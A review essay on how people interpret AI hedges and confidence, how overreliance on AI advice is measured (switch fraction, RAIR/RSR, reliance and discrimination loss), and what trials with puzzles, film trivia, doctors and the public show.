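For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people interpret words for probability. Petridis and colleagues use Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies as their benchmark. It found broad agreement on most expressions. The main exception was "possible", which some people took to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. The average of about 37% therefore describes neither group well. The models' average for the word was higher, at about 51%.

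Negative expressions can also be misread. People don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, since the average probabilities they assign to the two words add up to only 85%, rather than 100%. Most of the models assign "unlikely" a higher probability than people do. If a model used the same scale when writing that side effects were unlikely, a patient would tend to infer a smaller risk than the model had estimated.

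Individual readers also differ, which an average conceals. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to give the lowest and highest probability that an AI answer seemed to express. English speakers gave ranges that were 23 points wide on average, and Hindi speakers gave ranges that were 29 points wide. For about 11% of the expressions, including "I guess d" in English, readers split into groups whose ranges did not overlap. These splits were most common in Japanese, where readers disagreed about whether a doubly hedged answer expressed almost no confidence or a moderate amount.

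Japanese speakers also read highly confident expressions as weaker than speakers of the other languages did. But an AI model wrote the expressions separately in each language, so some of the differences may come from the expressions rather than the readers. Only seven to ten people rated the expressions in each language. The researchers also excluded people who read very confident phrases as weak or very doubtful ones as strong. Some of those people were surely careless, but others may have really understood the phrases that way, so interpretations could vary more than the results show.

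Numbers avoid some of this vagueness, but they can still be ambiguous. In 2005 Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. To a forecaster, it means that rain follows on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. New York was the only city where most people chose that meaning. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred to think it would rain 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. Similarly, if a chatbot says it is "70% sure" of a three-paragraph answer, that could mean that seven in ten such answers are entirely right, or that about 70% of the statements in this one are right.

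Hedges strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time when it began with the neutral phrase "I would answer it's", so people seem to treat an answer without a hedge as fairly dependable. The task was a simulated trivia game without real model output, so people had little besides the phrase to judge by.

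*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a more realistic test, in which 404 participants answered medical questions with help from an AI system and could also consult other sources. When the system's answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Their accuracy seems to have improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. They may be right, but finding a significant effect for one phrasing and not for the other does not by itself show that the two differ.

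### What else do readers go by?

When every answer sounds equally sure, readers have to rely on other cues, such as whether the answer seems plausible. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". This test catches absurd errors but not plausible, fluent ones. Length can also mislead. A long explanation from a person can be a sign of knowledge because it takes effort to produce, but a chatbot can write a hundred words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

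A friendly tone may also make people more inclined to agree with a chatbot. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them. About half the participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the others saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!". The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer.

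Yazan and colleagues present this as evidence that warmth increases overreliance. However, the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, although it narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the effect across all answers. Warmth may therefore have made people more agreeable in general without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That would still be harmful with a chatbot that is often wrong, but it would help people who are too sceptical of a good one.

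Links to sources can also make an answer look well supported, as earlier research found even for fabricated references, but few people in this experiment opened them. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited, and the chatbot's links made up only 1% of visits to pages without AI content. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted pages without AI content for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person, and they were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one.

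When the participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were less likely to accept its answer, which helped them when the answer was wrong but hurt them when it was right. Those who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer.

Readers can still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in a model's answers under four displays, and under all four they were significantly more confident when the model was right. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that readers do slightly better than chance. Readers evidently notice some signs of error, but too few to identify which answers need checking.

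### Is the model or the reader at fault?

Suppose a user accepts a wrong answer. If the chatbot stated a confidence of 95% and answers with that label are right only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident, and the user isn't at fault for believing it. If the model's internal confidence was low but the answer sounded certain, the wording is at fault. The user is at fault if the answer began "I'm not sure" and she accepted it anyway because it was long and friendly, although the product's designers chose the style that misled her.

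In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, much of readers' difficulty in telling right AI answers from wrong ones came from information missing from the text they were given. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.75 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect, so even a reader who could see it would have missed many errors. Readers given the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed about two-thirds of the gap between readers and model for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. Not all of the remaining gap is the readers' fault, because the three phrases used could not convey every difference in confidence.

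Better wording would not help when the model's confidence is itself misplaced. Gani and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It got 6% of them right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wording of its reasoning scored 0.68 for decisiveness, while three measures of its internal confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.73. These scores describe its reasoning steps, not its final answers, so they are not directly comparable with the 6%. On average, the wording matched the model's confidence quite well, but even a reader who understood it perfectly would have had little warning that nearly all the answers were wrong.

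Users would still make these errors if the model improved. Someone who trusts long answers more than short ones will misjudge even a well-calibrated chatbot, unless it also adjusts the length of its answers. Designers can try to counter such habits through the interface, but they first need to know which fault they are correcting. To find out, they can show users the same answer with different wording, length and tone, and compare users' estimates of how likely it is to be right with both the model's confidence and whether it is right. Users may also become more confident in their own judgement after receiving wrong advice, so the test should record their confidence in their final answers as well as in the AI's.

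## How is overreliance measured?

Researchers measure reliance by observing users' decisions, usually in the judge-advisor set-up, because a user's confidence in an AI's answer doesn't show whether she acts on it.

Suppose a birdwatcher listens to 200 recordings. Each recording is of one of two similar warbler species. She names the bird, sees an identification app's answer, and can then change her own. Her first answer matches the app's for 100 recordings, and they are right about 80 of these and wrong about 20. They disagree about the other 100, where the app is right 70 times and she is right 30 times.

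### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the *agreement fraction*, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It can be high even when the person doesn't rely on the AI. If the birdwatcher ignores the app completely, her agreement fraction is still 50%, because half of her initial answers already matched the app's.

The *switch fraction* avoids this problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the number of times a user switches to the AI's answer, divided by the number of initial disagreements. If the birdwatcher ignores the app, her switch fraction is 0%. If she adopts its answer in 80 of the 100 disagreements, it is 80%, regardless of who was right. That 80% could leave her right 90 times out of 100, if she accepted all 70 of the app's right answers and 10 wrong ones, or only 50 times, if she accepted 50 right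 answers and all 30 wrong ones.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the birdwatcher guesses that a flock has 40 birds, the app counts 60, and she settles on 50, the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether the flock really had 40 birds or 60. The measure is also erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who moves from 59 to 61 after the app says 60 has a weight of advice of 2.

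### Acceptance of wrong advice

Many experiments measure overreliance, as distinct from reliance in general, by counting how often people's final answers match the AI's when it is wrong. The app gives wrong answers for 50 recordings. The birdwatcher had made the same mistake on 20 of them and was right about the other 30. Suppose she follows the app in 80 disagreements chosen at random. She then accepts 24 of the 30 wrong answers and keeps the 20 she had given herself, so her overreliance is 44 out of 50, or 88%. But if she had ignored the app, she would still have given those 20 wrong answers, and her measured overreliance would be 40% even though the app had no influence on her.

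Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this mixes up two kinds of mistake. In one, the AI talks someone out of a right answer. In the other, the person would have been wrong anyway. Their own measure leaves out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed at first, and it has two parts:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the user switches to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
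- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the user keeps her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A perfect user scores 100% on both RAIR and RSR. If the birdwatcher follows the app in a random 80% of disagreements, her RAIR is 80% and her RSR is 20%. If she always ignores it, her RAIR is 0% and her RSR is 100%.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure in an experiment with 200 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. RAIR was 30% without highlights and 39% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 72% without highlights and 69% with them,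 not a significant difference.

Without highlights, participants kept their first answer 72% of the time when it was right (the RSR) and 70% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but the similar rates suggest that participants were reluctant to change their minds and could barely tell good advice from bad. With highlights, they followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, so the highlights may have helped a little.

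Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, can separate this ability from a general willingness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it by treating acceptance of right advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm, again counting only disagreements. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms, then

sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

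criterion c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the user can't tell right advice from wrong, and a negative c means she leans towards accepting advice. The average rates in the hotel experiment give a d′ of about 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them, both very low.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Suppose 10% of an AI's statements are wrong. If a missed error is as harmful as a needless correction, a user should correct a statement only when what she notices is more than nine times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is right. If a missed error is nine times as harmful, she should correct a statement whenever what she notices is more likely if it is wrong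 than if it is right.

### When accepting a wrong answer is sensible

Suppose nothing in the recordings helps the birdwatcher tell the app's right answers from its wrong ones. She knows only that the app is right in 70% of their disagreements. Her best policy is to follow it every time, which makes her right in 70 of 100 disagreements. For every ten recommendations she rejected, she would end up with four fewer right answers on average. But she also accepts all 30 of the app's wrong answers, so she scores 100% on the usual measure of overreliance, and her RSR is 0.

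*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls such measures *outcome-graded* because they depend on whether the AI turns out to be right. It describes two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI is "appropriate" in one case and "inappropriate" in the other, although nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer a *strategy-graded* definition, under which reliance is appropriate when one would expect the AI to do better than the person. By this standard, the nurse with the highly reliable dose calculator relied on it appropriately.

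Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They agree that people should always follow an AI that is better on average if its errors are random, but they intend their measure for tasks where many errors have a pattern.

Strategy-graded measures judge reliance by expected performance, so the result depends on what information the expectation uses. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers recognise this and override the automatic setting. A beginner who leaves it on is acting sensibly given what he knows, though he is relying on the camera more than its reliability in snow warrants. Whether he is overreliant depends on whether he is judged by what he knows or by what he could have known.

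### How much people rely, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make strategy-graded reliance measurable. They define a person's *reliance level* as the chance that she follows the AI when it and she disagree:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

Now suppose wind is audible in some of the recordings. Of the 100 disagreements, 60 involve clear recordings, and the app is right about 54 of them. The other 40 involve windy recordings, and the app is right about only 16 of them.

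Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows exactly what it implies. The *rational baseline* is the best score this decision-maker can get by always or never following the AI, without looking at individual cases. Here it is 70. The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score when using the information in each case. An ideal birdwatcher follows the app on clear recordings and uses her own judgment on windy ones, so she is right 54 + 24 = 78 times. She follows the app 60% of the time, which is the appropriate level of reliance. The eight-point gap between baseline and benchmark is the most she and the app can gain by working together.

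A real birdwatcher who follows the app in 80 disagreements at random gets 80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 62 right. An ideal one who had to follow it in 80 cases would choose all 60 clear recordings and 20 of the windy ones, and would get 54 + 8 + 12 = 74 right. Guo and colleagues use this third score to split the real birdwatcher's loss in two:

reliance loss = (78 − 74) / 8 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (74 − 62) / 8 = 1.5

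*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. The table shows both losses for six ways of using the app in the 100 disagreements.

| How she uses the app | Times she follows it | Wrong advice accepted | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0 | 0% | 30 | 6 | 0 |
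| Follows it at random | 60 | 60% | 54 | 0 | 3 |
| Follows it at random | 80 | 80% | 62 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Follows it on all clear and half the windy recordings | 80 | 60% | 74 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 100% | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it on clear recordings only | 60 | 20% | 78 | 0 | 0 |

The birdwatcher who follows the app in 60 random cases has the appropriate level of reliance, but she gets fewer answers right than the one who follows it in 80. A warning that made people follow the app less often, without helping them notice the wind, would therefore reduce "overreliance" but make their answers worse.

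Guo and colleagues point out that the conventional definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. The birdwatcher who follows the app in 80 random cases does worse than the app alone, which suggests she should rely on it more. But 24 of her 38 mistakes come from accepting its wrong answers, which suggests she should rely on it less. Separating the two losses resolves the contradiction, because it shows that her main problem is following the app in the wrong cases. If there were no wind to notice, the benchmark would fall to 70, and someone who always followed the app would lose nothing.

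Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments with this method. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so better explanations would need to help people see which answers to doubt.

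In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. That experiment could show little about how well people combine their judgement with an AI's. A small gap between benchmark and baseline also makes both losses look large, because they are divided by the gap. If the gap were one right answer instead of eight, a discrimination loss of 12 right answers would appear as 12 instead of 1.5.

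The benchmark can be hard to estimate when every question is a different text, because the data contain no repeated cases that show when the AI tends to be right. A benchmark fitted to such data may assume that an ideal decision-maker would know which individual questions the AI got wrong, even though nobody could have foreseen those errors. Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark for their main results, then confirmed their conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar questions.

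Guo and colleagues' benchmark, even when estimated well, assumes that the user can interpret everything she is shown. If a traveller who can't read Japanese accepts a wrong translation of a menu, their method would count her mistake as discrimination loss, although she may be doing as well as she can. The method also applies only when the final choice is between the person's answer and the AI's, so it can't be used for the numerical estimates that researchers study with the weight of advice.

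### What studies measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found no consensus on what to measure. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported how often people accepted wrong advice, and ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR). Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so measures probably vary even more across the wider field.

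Studies differ in what they count as overreliance as well as in the formula they use, so two studies can report different rates for identical behaviour. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used the traditional view, ten used that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Suppose a person and an AI make the same mistake and the person sticks to it. This is overreliance under the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. If the person instead drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, this is appropriate under the first two views but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

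In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly laypeople or online crowd workers. Many of them may have been unable to recognise a wrong recommendation, so their acceptance of wrong advice is weak evidence about doctors or translators, who know more about the task and have more to lose. Seven studies also used simulated AI systems instead of real ones.

In twenty studies, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice. Switch fraction, RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without that first answer, but asking for it may change how people behave. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away, though their discrimination loss was slightly higher. People often ask a chatbot before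 they have an answer of their own, so these experiments may understate how much people rely on chatbots in everyday life.

*Beyond AI advice* estimates how often people accept advice without asking them for an answer first. It compares people who received advice with a group who did not. If 50% of the unaided group call a review fake, and 70% of the advised group do so after the AI calls it fake, the advice raised the share by 20 of a possible 50 percentage points, which is an acceptance rate of 40%. The method gives a group average and can't identify which individuals the advice persuaded.

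### Why conversations break these measures

All these measures need a recommendation that the user either takes or rejects, but conversations with chatbots often don't contain one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user choosing between options A and B. A chatbot might argue for both, or recommend A with some doubts. If the user finds its argument for A convincing but chooses B, her choice counts as a rejection of the advice, even though the conversation may have shaped how she decided.

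For writing and coding, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version. Researchers could count the edits between the two versions or compare the meaning of their sentences and paragraphs. They could also track how the user's position shifts from turn to turn and whether the user opens sources. These measures would capture partial reliance, but a user might keep most of the model's text because it was good.

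Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging whether reliance was appropriate by its outcomes rather than by the model's outputs. Researchers would check whether the user reached her goal and whether her wellbeing suffered. They would do this immediately for a factual question, but days or weeks later for advice. Under the matching definition of underreliance, a user underrelies if she doesn't rely on the model and misses an outcome she could have achieved only by relying on it.

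This approach can cover questions with no right answer, but it is outcome-graded in Fok and Weld's sense, so luck still affects the result. Researchers also can't observe what would have happened to the same user if she had relied on the model. They could randomly give some people access to a chatbot and compare their outcomes with those of people without access. That would show whether access helps on average, but not who relied on it too much.

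Records of real harm avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms from AI, and counted an incident as overreliance only when all three agreed. These incidents have increased since 2015 as AI has spread, and their share of all reports has been sustained. The database can't show how common overreliance is, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported, and doesn't count the times people relied on AI without harm.

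### Signs of overreliance in behaviour

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people behave during a conversation. Their 77 participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the article task and 20 in the travel task, and instructed it to defend them if challenged.

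For the article and trip tasks, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's work. For the ranking task, they based it on how much further participants' rankings were from an expert ranking with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers split these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar sequences, and found five patterns related to overreliance.

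| Behaviour | Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task | Article, trip | Pattern absent | Careful reading at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | A return to its answer for each item | One look at its answer, then independent work |
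| Editing | Article | Quick scrolling and large blocks of pasted text | Precise changes to particular passages |
| Pausing | Ranking | A long pause, then follow-up questions to the chatbot | Pattern absent |

Surprisingly, pausing did not seem to protect these participants from errors, perhaps because some took their doubts about the chatbot's answer back to the chatbot. One wrote that after they discussed the disagreement, "it convinced me". This pattern may depend on the chatbot having been instructed to defend its mistakes, since one that admitted them might have had the opposite effect. The pattern also came from only nine people.

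Part of the link between copying and overreliance comes from how the researchers scored the work, since someone who pastes a paragraph unchanged keeps any errors in it. But a participant who wrote a very short summary could leave out planted errors without noticing them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-minute limit for each task may also have encouraged shortcuts, and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

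A larger problem is that the chatbot's answers contained planted errors in every task where people used it. Pasting its text unchanged would have been efficient if the text had been right, so these patterns may be signs of heavy reliance in general rather than overreliance. Researchers could test this by giving some participants an accurate chatbot and checking whether any of the behaviours become less common.

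## How readily do people follow wrong AI advice when they make decisions?

An experiment can distinguish overreliance from heavy reliance in general only if its AI is right on some questions and wrong on others of similar difficulty. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments, in which 1,372 participants each tried seven short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

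Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory. The third who had no chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

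The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have thought of its wrong answer anyway. Suppose the people who consulted it would otherwise have got 46% of the puzzles right, like the group without it. They rejected wrong advice only 20% of the time, so they got at most 20% of those puzzles right. The wrong advice therefore made them miss a puzzle they would have solved in at least a quarter of these cases, and in most of the others they would have been wrong without it. The true share may be lower, since people who dislike effortful thinking used the chatbot more and may be worse at such puzzles.

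Access to the chatbot also raised accuracy overall. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right, five percentage points more than people without it. In a test with 3,793 British and American adults, the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) found that AI advice can also reduce biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, depending on the bias and on how the advice is designed.

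Shaw and Nave call their participants' behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show that people adopted the answers, but not how much they thought about them first. Some may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. The results on confidence are more worrying. People with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it, and this gap was larger than the gap in accuracy. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

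### When people could say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants got a puzzle wrong if they didn't answer it. Outside a laboratory, people can often decline to answer, or put off a decision until they know more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time.

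In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat that used pre-recorded wrong answers to remove the risk of the AI failing to respond, those figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether people won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

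| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional advice, confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Optional advice, reminders of payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

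The AI replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the middle experiment, when there was no payment, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers from 40% to 87%. About 30 of those 47 percentage points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right. In the experiment that measured confidence, access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 when there was no payment.

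Participants were right to say "I don't know" less often, given what they believed. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Without payment, they lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they had little reason to decline. With payment, answering is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with AI advice put that chance at about 74%. Their mistake was to believe the AI so readily, and it lost them money under the payment rule. In the middle experiment, the average loss works out to about 36 cents over six questions with AI and 3 cents without.

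The questions were also chosen to make the AI fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the other five. With one of these models, many of the people who switched from "I don't know" to an answer would have been right. The experiments are good evidence that people are more willing to answer when an AI's answer is available, but they can't show how often this leads to mistakes when the model is usually right.

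### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Doctors know far more about diagnosis than most people know about the turtle in *Momo*, and a wrong answer matters more to them than getting the turtle's colour wrong does to most people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

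About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who received unaltered recommendations scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The trial shows that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with good advice. But every doctor had received the training and had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the training helped.

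The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions had a larger effect on radiologists. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

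A large trial of AI-supported mammography in real screening in Sweden had a much better outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

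The two results are compatible. The Swedish trial shows whether a particular AI system does more good than harm, but its figures describe the performance of radiologists and AI together, so the radiologists may still have accepted some wrong suggestions. How much this matters depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. If very experienced radiologists always responded as they did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, they would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly with a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and almost 82% with one that is wrong 2% of the time.

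### When doctors follow good advice too rarely

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how 46 physicians in dermatology used CORA, an assistant they built that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

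In 219 cases, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right (RAIR) and kept their own in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong (RSR). They distinguished right advice from wrong better than people in the hotel-review experiment, who followed both almost equally often. But CORA was right in 171 of the 219 cases, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 141. They would have had 30 more right answers if they had always followed CORA, so judged by expected performance, they relied on it too little.

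Whether physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Physicians were also more likely to accept right advice when it appeared to have support, doing so in 77% of cases compared with 34% when it did not.

These comparisons are not randomised, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Relying on the sources was also reasonable, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the others. But a source can appear to support a wrong answer, and these physicians had few other ways to notice the error.

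Other studies find that doctors leave good advice unused. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish these notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written themselves.

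### Members of the public with a medical problem

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have less knowledge to judge its answers with. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK fictional medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that could explain the symptoms. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

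Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Some of this loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models could also respond inconsistently. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

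The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, so in at least 31% of cases, the user had seen a relevant condition but named none in the final answer. Accepting every suggestion would not have solved this apparent underreliance, because only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were relevant. Of the conditions that users named in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out good suggestions.

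Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and one that asked users about missing symptoms and gave a clear recommendation could avoid much of the loss. But more knowledge alone would not be enough, because the three tested models already did far better without users than with them.

### Following personal advice

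People followed advice much more readily in a trial that had no right answers. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 76% of them reported following its advice. In a control group that talked about hobbies, 60% reported following the chatbot's advice, so many people seem willing to say they followed advice whatever the topic.

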